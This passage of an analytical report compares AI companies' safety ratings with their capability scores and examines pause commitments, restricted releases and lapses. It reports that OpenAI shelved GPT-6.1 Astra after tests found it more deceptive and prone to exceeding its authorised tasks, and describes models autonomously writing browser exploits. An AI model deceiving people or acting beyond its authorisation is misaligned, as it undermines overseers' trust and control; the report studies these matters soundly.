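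Among the top three companies, safety ratings have been almost no guide to capability rank. Anthropic came first in every edition of the Index but was never first on the ECI at these dates. In December 2025, the two rankings of these companies were exact opposites. The most capable company has also changed often. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4, which led the ECI for about a year, has stayed in front for much more than three months. Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it. The Index comes out about twice a year, so its ranking could not keep up with such changes even if safety and capability were closely linked.

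Epoch's revisions can change the leader too. In one version of its data from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September version, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, although neither model had changed.

Below the top three, the safety and capability rankings match somewhat better, but only in the latest edition. The correlation among the other six companies was 0.71 in June 2026. Without Mistral it falls to 0.5, and more than a fifth of random orders would give a correlation at least that high. In December 2025, the correlation among the five companies below the top three was only 0.2. DeepSeek and Alibaba had better models than Z.ai and Meta but lower safety scores, although all four scores were between 0.98 and 1.12.

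### The ranking in late 2026

Anthropic took the lead on the ECI with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, six days after the Index's evidence cutoff. Counting that model would raise the correlation for the nine companies slightly, to 0.92, because Anthropic and OpenAI would then be in the same order on both lists.

By the middle of August, the correlation between the July ratings and ECI scores had fallen to 0.75. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had the best models of the nine companies, but Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had all passed Meta (DeepSeek by only 0.02 points). The Index also leaves out Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3, released in July, scored 157.3. A month later, the best model from Google, one of the institute's top three companies, scored 157.1, and the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

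The leaders' models have since scored much higher. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174, which Bogaart and colleagues compare with the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month and scored about the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says the two top the ECI, although neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 also ranks first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and a headline from Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second.

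Google is behind these two. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October and called this the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Google was then three points behind the leaders, but Fable 5.2 widened the gap to eight points less than three weeks later. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index.

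Among the other six companies in the Index, the highest ECI score by mid-August was Alibaba's 156.4. Even Alibaba would have needed to gain almost ten points to catch Gemini 4 Argon, a rise that usually takes the frontier about eight months. The three highest-rated companies are therefore very probably still the three most capable of the nine. They currently rank in the same order on safety practices and capability, but Anthropic and OpenAI are too close on capability for their order to mean much.

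### How many months separate the companies

A gap in ECI points is easier to interpret as a gap in time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month. A more direct method is to count the months between the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high as a company's best model and the release of that best model. The table shows these gaps for models released by 13 August 2026.

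| Company | July 2026 grade | Best model | ECI | First frontier model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5 |
| Alibaba | D- | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5 |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | F | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 |
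| Meta | D+ | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 |
| Z.ai | D- | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 |
| Mistral | F | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 |

Two of the three companies with an F were about six months behind the frontier, barely further than Google DeepMind, which got a C. Only Mistral was more than a year behind. A small revision to the scores can change a lag by a month or two. For example, DeepSeek and Meta scored about a tenth of a point above GPT-5.2 Pro, and if they had scored slightly below it, their lag would have been eight months.

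Epoch AI's own estimates for larger groups are similar. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For the best open-weight models, which include those of several low-rated companies, it estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be about seven months, so estimates of the same gap can differ considerably depending on the method.

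A low-rated company six months behind the leaders will still soon reach most of the abilities that worried them. Z.ai received a D- overall and an F for risk assessment in the July 2026 Index. That autumn, Epoch's researchers gave its open-weight model GLM 5.3 the security fixes for Firefox before users had received them. Bogaart and colleagues describe how the model worked out from the fixes how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The same method failed against Chrome, though Epoch's researchers thought a stronger model or better prompts might succeed.

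According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity overall as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. The capability gap created by a six-month lag also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch's trend for earlier models. If progress continues at that faster pace, a company that stays six months behind could see its models fall further below the best ones, but they would still gain dangerous abilities sooner than the old trend implied.

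## Why ratings and capability go together or come apart

The link between safety ratings and capability could come from how raters choose companies and indicators. It could also come from the companies' finances, legal obligations or leadership, or from the dangers of their own models. These explanations predict different things, and most can be roughly checked against the ratings.

### Which companies the raters choose

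Adding or dropping a company or two can transform a correlation. In this invented example, a rater starts with six companies, A to F.

| Companies rated | Order by capability | Order by safety | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | A B C D E F | C B A D E F | 0.77 |
| Only the three most capable | A B C | C B A | −1 |
| All six and a newcomer, G | A G B C D E F | C B A D E F G | 0.25 |

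Across the six companies, there is a fairly strong link between higher capability and better safety ratings. A rater who covered only the three most capable would find the exact opposite, and one who added G, a capable company with poor safety practices, to the six would find almost no link.

Choosing companies by capability usually narrows the range of capability and hides a real link (the second row). The AI Safety Index's selection rule therefore cannot by itself have created the correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in June 2026. But DeepSeek and probably Mistral are exceptions to that rule. They came eighth and ninth on both lists, and without them the correlation is 0.79.

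The Index also leaves out the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance, as do the other company ratings. Moonshot is the most important omission because its model Kimi K3 is so capable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score that put Kimi K3 four to five months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI later gave the model a higher score, which would have ranked Moonshot third among ten companies in mid-August.

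The correlation for the nine rated companies was 0.75 at that point. Adding Moonshot would have changed it to 0.82 if Moonshot had the third-best safety rating, 0.65 if it ranked between Alibaba and xAI, and 0.48 if it ranked last. A low ranking seems more likely because, as scaling01 points out, Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and none covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or any other safety-relevant subject.

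SaferAI's ratings have a different bias. SaferAI scores only companies that have published a safety framework and leaves out the rest instead of giving them 0%, which makes the link between ratings and capability look stronger. MiniMax, for example, promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published it when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. In November 2025 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no frameworks either, yet their models were more capable than those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Giving Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai 0% would cut the correlation between SaferAI's scores and the ECI from 0.67 to about 0.37.

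### Indicators that suit frontier developers

Some indicators in the AI Safety Index reward work that mainly a rich developer of very capable models needs or can afford:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, and the extra tools and computing power that bring those capabilities out
- human uplift trials
- testing by outside specialists before release
- monitoring of the models that a company's own staff use
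- published safety research, and money or model access for outside researchers
- capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

These indicators fall into three of the six domains: risk assessment, existential safety and safety frameworks. If they created the link between ratings and capability, most of the lead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have in the ratings should come from those domains. The table converts the July 2026 letter grades into points and compares these three companies with the other six.

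| Domain | Top three, average | Other six, average | Lead | Share of total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 19% |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 12% |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 16% |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 14% |
| Governance | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 | 19% |
| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 19% |

The three domains supply 48% of the lead, slightly less than the half they would supply if all six domains contributed equally. The figures are approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. If the nine companies are ranked on only the other three domains, the correlation with the ECI is still about 0.9, so the overlap can't be the main reason for the correlation.

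The leaders stand out most on published research. The Future of Life Institute counted 127 papers relevant to extreme risks between 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic published 46 of them, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The other four companies published none. But research is one of four indicators in its domain, and that domain adds less to the lead than any other. Human uplift trials add nothing to the lead because no company reported one.

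AI Lab Watch gave this kind of work much more weight. Risk assessment and support for safety research accounted for about 21 of Anthropic's 27 points. AI Lab Watch's scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with capability, but the correlation should have been especially high if overlap explained the results.

### Money and staff

Money pays for the computing power behind a strong model and can also pay for safety teams, outside testers and research. If money explained the link between safety ratings and capability, a wealthy company near the frontier should get at least a decent grade.

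xAI did not. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F five months later. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI does pay outsiders who report security flaws, up to about $20,000 for the most serious, but its programme excludes model behaviour and AI safety. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that defeats its safeguards across the board, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one against GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. These sums are trivial for a company of xAI's size.

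Many other indicators, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, cost almost nothing to satisfy. Yet only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, have published theirs. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, has not. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA could also easily afford to write better frameworks, but none of them scored above 18% in SaferAI's ratings.

A lack of money may still limit what smaller developers can do. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a similar fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. A start-up would find it harder to spend this much. None of the Index's 37 indicators records safety budgets or staff numbers, so readers can't use it to work out how much a given amount of spending improves a grade.

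### Law and disclosure customs

State laws require large American developers to publish safety frameworks, and these companies were already used to publishing voluntary policies. Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators. A rating built on public documents should therefore favour American companies, which also happen to have the strongest models.

National differences cannot explain the whole link between ratings and capability, because it also appears within one country. Among the five American-owned companies in the July 2026 Index, the correlation with the ECI is 0.9. National differences do help explain why the Chinese companies score so low. The next table gives average grades, in points, for the five American-owned companies and for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

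| Domain | American-owned | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Governance | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, where reviewers look at benchmark results and reported incidents more than at a company's own policies. This may mean that Chinese companies take more care than their documents show. Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey support this reading. It said it keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days and watches for suspicious behaviour as it happens, although it has no public plan for such monitoring. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so they would have received no credit for any similar practices.

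A Chinese company's F in the risk assessment domain may reflect a real lack of testing, not just unfamiliar paperwork, because Chinese law deals with everyday harms more directly than with catastrophic ones. Companies must register algorithms, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of their training data. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Official technical standards are voluntary in name, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. However, no binding national rule or official standard says how to test for the risks of frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangers, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. A Chinese company can therefore obey every rule without running the tests that earn credit in that domain.

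The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how much credit to give companies for complying with Chinese rules. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing a set of Chinese industry commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. The institute also criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which it described as "complete passivity". SaferAI doesn't face this question because none of the twelve frameworks it scored comes from a Chinese company.

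The legal explanation fits Mistral less well. Mistral works under the EU's AI Act and has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, yet it came last in the Index. This may be partly because a company can satisfy the Code by giving its framework only to the EU's AI Office, in which case raters cannot see it or give credit for it. But secrecy would not explain Mistral's F for current harms, where it did badly on safety benchmarks, or the reviewers' complaint that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

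### Founders and recruits

The same people might push a company towards both capable models and careful practices. Founders who expect AI to become extremely powerful have reason both to build it early and to worry about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote safe or responsible development into their founding aims, and Anthropic has come first in every edition of the Index. A good safety record could also improve capability by attracting researchers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings partly because their reputation affects hiring.

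Founders' stated concerns about safety are not enough to ensure good safety practices, as xAI again shows. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a legal purpose of benefiting society and the environment, and gave up that status in May 2024. Its founder, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety. The reviewers contrasted his public statements with the company's conduct. A defender of this explanation could reply that it depends on whom a company hires and promotes, but no rater tracks that.

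Tests of models give some support to the idea that companies have lasting habits. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models' safety with their capability, measured by two tests of knowledge and reasoning. After adjustment for capability, differences between organisations accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on misalignment and 57% on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Within organisations, more capable models were not consistently safer or less safe, with average correlations of −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks.

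If capability alone made models safer, a company's stronger models should usually have been safer than its weaker ones. A factor shared by all of a company's models fits the results better. That factor could be its staff's values, but it could equally be its training methods, its budget or its customers' demands.

### Capability that forces precautions

Strong models might lead to better safety practices, because a company with a dangerous model has more to guard against. This has clearly happened at some companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had become capable enough to help with weapons to reach a set threshold. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company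 added safeguards.

In both cases, though, the company had already set a threshold and tested the model against it. Without those steps, a stronger model doesn't trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI decided in 2025 that GPT-5 needed them because it had reached the company's "High" level of risk. The ECI scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150, and by June 2026 Alibaba, xAI and Z.ai all had models that scored higher. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Alibaba's flagship model and no details of any for Z.ai's. xAI published test scores without assigning a level of risk. The ECI measures general ability, so these models may be weaker than GPT-5 in biology, but their developers had published too little for outsiders to know.

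Changes over time do not fit the explanation well either. All eight companies that appeared in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions released more capable models in between, but only Meta's safety score rose. The reviewers may have expected more of stronger models, in which case a company would have had to improve its practices just to keep its score.

G42 shows that a company can make strong safety commitments without having a frontier model. Epoch AI has no capability score for it, but it came third in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for its management-level risk committee, which includes senior staff such as its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and 90% for promising annual outside audits. No other company scored as high on either. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so expert advice may have led G42 to make the kind of commitments that other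 companies made because their models were dangerous.

Governments can also make the most capable developers take precautions. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both interventions came after the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they did not affect the July grades. In later editions, raters would need to distinguish such restrictions from those a company chose itself.

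### Explanations the data cannot separate

Meta's rise looks at first like the best chance to identify a cause, because its safety score and its capability went up together. But too much changed at once:

- The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership.
- Its new model, Muse Spark, reached the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards.
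- It published a fuller framework in April 2026, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.
- It answered the institute's survey for the first time.

Money is unlikely to explain Meta's improvement, since the company was already very rich when it scored lower. New leaders, a more dangerous model and new laws could each have produced the improvement. The survey could also have revealed practices that Meta already had.

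The top three companies pose the same difficulty. All of them are well funded, American-owned and close to the frontier, and they publish far more safety research than anyone else, so statistical methods cannot separate the effects of these traits. Comparing them with xAI narrows the possibilities a little, because xAI has ample money, is subject to the same American laws and has often been near the frontier. Its low rating suggests that a company's own priorities, whether set by its founders, managers or staff, make a large difference. That conclusion rests mainly on one company, which stopped answering the survey.

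From 2028, the Illinois law on outside audits could provide a better test of whether legal duties drive the ratings. If they do, companies covered by the law should improve on auditing regardless of their capability, while similar companies it doesn't cover should not. If the gap between xAI and the leaders stays as wide, differences in priorities will look more important.

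## Whether ratings reflect what companies do when caution is costly

One way to test whether safety ratings reflect caution is to check whether higher-rated companies gave up more speed or sales when these conflicted with safety. A case is informative only if the company stood to lose something by being careful and made the decision itself.

Two prominent restrictions of June 2026 fail that test because the US government was behind them, so they don't show what the companies would have done on their own. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government barred non-citizens from using it three days later. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. It lost nearly three weeks of sales of the model, but it called the security flaw behind the order "narrow". OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected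 partners at the government's request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

How much a voluntary decision reveals depends on whether a careless company would have made it too. Suppose that a careful company would hold back a faulty model 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, since a faulty model can also drive away customers. Someone who first thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after seeing it hold back a model, put the chance that it is careful at

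0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Suppose also that 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would publish a promise to pause. Seeing the promise raises the chance that a company is careful only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. These percentages are invented, but promises are weaker evidence than sacrifices whenever careless companies find promises easier to make.

The table lists the main events and each company's score in the AI Safety Index before and after them.

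| Date | Company | Event | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed a security commitment days before releasing Claude 4 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| July and August 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a model card, then dropped thresholds from its framework | 1.23 | 1.17 |
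| February to April 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pause commitment, gave up a Pentagon contract and kept Mythos from the public | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 2.28 | No newer edition |

The two large rises came between the first and second editions, when the Future of Life Institute changed its method, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers reacted to the events.

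### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list it recommends for the whole industry.

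Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety, and the third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of protection against theft of model weights as "currently not possible".

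These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Many critics regarded the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and commenters debated the post at length. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another argued that a company has not committed itself to anything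 if it can change the commitment at any time.

Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he said he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what.

The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

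Version 3 still made a substantial difference. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could loosen if competitors did not match them, but it now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors adopt stricter ones or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to view the update more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept all its existing protections and partly because they had never thought it likely to pause.

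The policy change is evidence against Anthropic's caution, though weaker evidence than releasing a model in breach of the policy would have been. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

### Pause promises at other companies

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backslid on its own pause commitments. There is a reasonable argument for such flexibility. Stelling and colleagues note the Frontier Model Forum's warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

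In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. All of them said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. This position might come from a careful company that feared losing its influence or from a careless one that expected the conditions never to be met.

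The July 2026 Index gave the withdrawal of these promises little weight. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies. Safety frameworks also make up only a sixth of the overall score, so a framework grade one full letter lower would have lowered Anthropic's score by about 0.17 points. Even an F would have left it with about 2.2 points, in second place.

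SaferAI's scoring is no more sensitive. Its criterion for halting development is worth 3.25% of the total, so a company that went from full marks to zero on it would lose about three points. That would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, but only because they were one point apart in SaferAI's paper.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after publishing version 3, Anthropic described Mythos, then its strongest model, and gave access only to trusted organisations. Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them, in some runs for less than $50. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

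Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to trusted organisations is better evidence of caution than anything in the company's framework. The model was finished and exceptionally good at valuable work, and Anthropic gave up most of the possible customers. But the trusted organisations could still use it, and a wave of attacks carried out with Mythos would have been disastrous for Anthropic's own business. A less careful company might have made the same choice just to protect its business.

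Readers of Anthropic's framework would have had little reason to expect the company to hold Mythos back. Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 removed the framework's references to cyber operations, which had never been one of its formal risk categories. SaferAI's method relies on the framework, so it would have given Anthropic no credit for the decision.

Anthropic, the top-rated company, dropped its pause commitment, which was its best-known safety promise. Within days it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. It also kept its strongest model off the open market. These decisions all came within about six weeks, and Anthropic's score in the next Index was 0.01 lower. The reviewers may have weighed the decisions against each other, or they may have given them little weight among everything else they graded.

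### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", despite its first place in the ratings. According to The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the main charge was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

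Max Tegmark, whose institute has ranked Anthropic first in every edition of its Index, was one of the signatories. The Center for AI Safety also runs the Risk Index, on which a Claude model scored best in late 2025. These positions are consistent because a company can be the best of a group and still fall far short of what the rater considers safe. Several reviewers for the July Index had already described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

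Anthropic defends continuing with the argument it made in February, that stopping alone would give less responsible developers the lead and end its own ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its critics doubt that a company with so much to gain from continuing can judge this fairly. No indicator in the ratings could settle the question, because it depends on what competitors and governments would do if Anthropic stopped.

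### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

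Of these events, this one comes closest to a test of caution. OpenAI had a product, a launch date and strong competitors, and there is no report that a government told it to stop. But the sacrifice was modest, because OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI acted out of caution or commercial interest, since businesses would not want to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

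David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's safety culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Both accounts could be true, because a company can stop one bad release and still constantly pressure its staff to approve the next. Robinson had also seen many decisions that never became public.

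OpenAI's second place in July is consistent with the shelving, but the reviewers' complaints about late outside testing and the power of OpenAI's leaders to override safety advice were less reassuring. The next edition of the Index will be the first that can reflect the shelving and Robinson's departure.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing the model's safety documentation. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this an "egregious failure" in an interview with TIME. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied in general terms, saying that the company was committed to developing AI safely and that the ratings did not capture all its safety work.

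The documentation may have been late because testing was unfinished or because nobody had written up the results. Unfinished testing would be a much more serious lapse, but in either case customers were using a frontier model before outsiders could examine the evidence that it was safe. Google's rating had given little reason to expect the delay. The company ranked second in the December 2024 Index, although with a D+.

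By July 2025, SaferAI's ratings covered only companies' frameworks, so they could not reflect Google's failure to publish documentation on time, which Campos condemned. Google's score had fallen to 20% by then, but the late documentation did not contribute to the drop. Semafor reported that the score was twice Meta's in October 2024, which would have put it at about 28%.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its promise to share evaluation results, and the next month it removed the draft thresholds that the model had exceeded. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had loosened other promises in the same revision. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain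 cases to "may notify". xAI might have had good reasons for these changes, such as finding that the thresholds measured the wrong thing, but it did not publish any.

xAI's ratings before the release were low, so they gave some warning. But the Future of Life Institute had placed it fourth of seven companies, ahead of Meta. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, notes that the reviewers had finished scoring before Grok 4 came out. In the next edition xAI lost just 0.06 points and kept its D. SaferAI lowered its score from 18% to 16%. A company had broken a promise and removed the limits its model had exceeded, and neither rating moved by more than two percentage points or a few hundredths of a grade point.

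### Whether higher-rated companies gave up more

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that visibly gave something up, held the top two places in the July 2026 Index. Two companies picked at random from the nine would be the top two once in 36 times. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of the nine never had a model as dangerous as Mythos to hold back. If only the top three had an opportunity to give something up, the chance rises to one in three.

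The public evidence is also uneven, because journalists follow Anthropic and OpenAI closely and these companies gain from announcing their restraint. If Z.ai had quietly delayed a model for two months, people outside the company might not know.

The lapses show less of a pattern, and include decisions by the companies ranked first, second and fourth at the time. Anthropic's record in May 2025, for example, was mixed. It applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, the first time it had used them. But days before the release, it removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats ready for models of that level, which Campos called a "very bad process". A freelance journalist's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, argued that the company might have abandoned an even earlier promise about its next level of safeguards. The article's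 correction adds that Anthropic had disclosed this change only in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions.

On balance, the events slightly support the idea that the top-rated companies are more willing to accept the costs of caution. They give much less support to using a company's score to predict its next decision. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, kept some costly precautions and dropped others within the same quarter.

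### How reliable stated commitments are

The Index's own reviewers are sceptical of what companies say. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

Much of the detailed evidence concerns lobbying. The reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month and was connected to a political action committee called Leading the Future. They found Google largely uncooperative on policy despite Hassabis's public concern about AI risk. This conduct shows that a company's public statements can be misleading, but a company that fights regulation may still test its models carefully. These examples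 are therefore weaker evidence about releases than the institute's general wording suggests.

The reviewers' findings on whistleblowing better reflect what companies do, though some of the evidence is allegation. The reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. Their evidence included OpenAI's alleged firing of an employee and Alibaba's retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

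The finding points to a weakness in the Index, which gives companies some credit for the kind of statement the panel distrusts, such as signing the Seoul commitments or the EU's Code of Practice. This credit has only a small effect on a company's score.

This criticism applies even more to SaferAI, which scores only documents. Stelling and colleagues reply that outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down. They see the risk of legal claims over a specific promise as part of the purpose.

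The reply is convincing if a framework is meant to make a company accountable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework can also help a company's own staff learn to manage risks that nobody fully understands. Vague and changeable wording may be sensible for that purpose. They conclude that existing frameworks suit internal learning better than accountability. A low score may therefore mean that a company wrote its framework mainly for its own staff, and a high score shows that outsiders have something definite to check.

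Promises also restrict some companies more than others. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Smaller companies may have found better practices, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies far from the frontier may be able to promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. For example, a promise not to release a model above a dangerous threshold doesn't restrict a company until it can build such a model.

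### Whether ratings change conduct or paperwork

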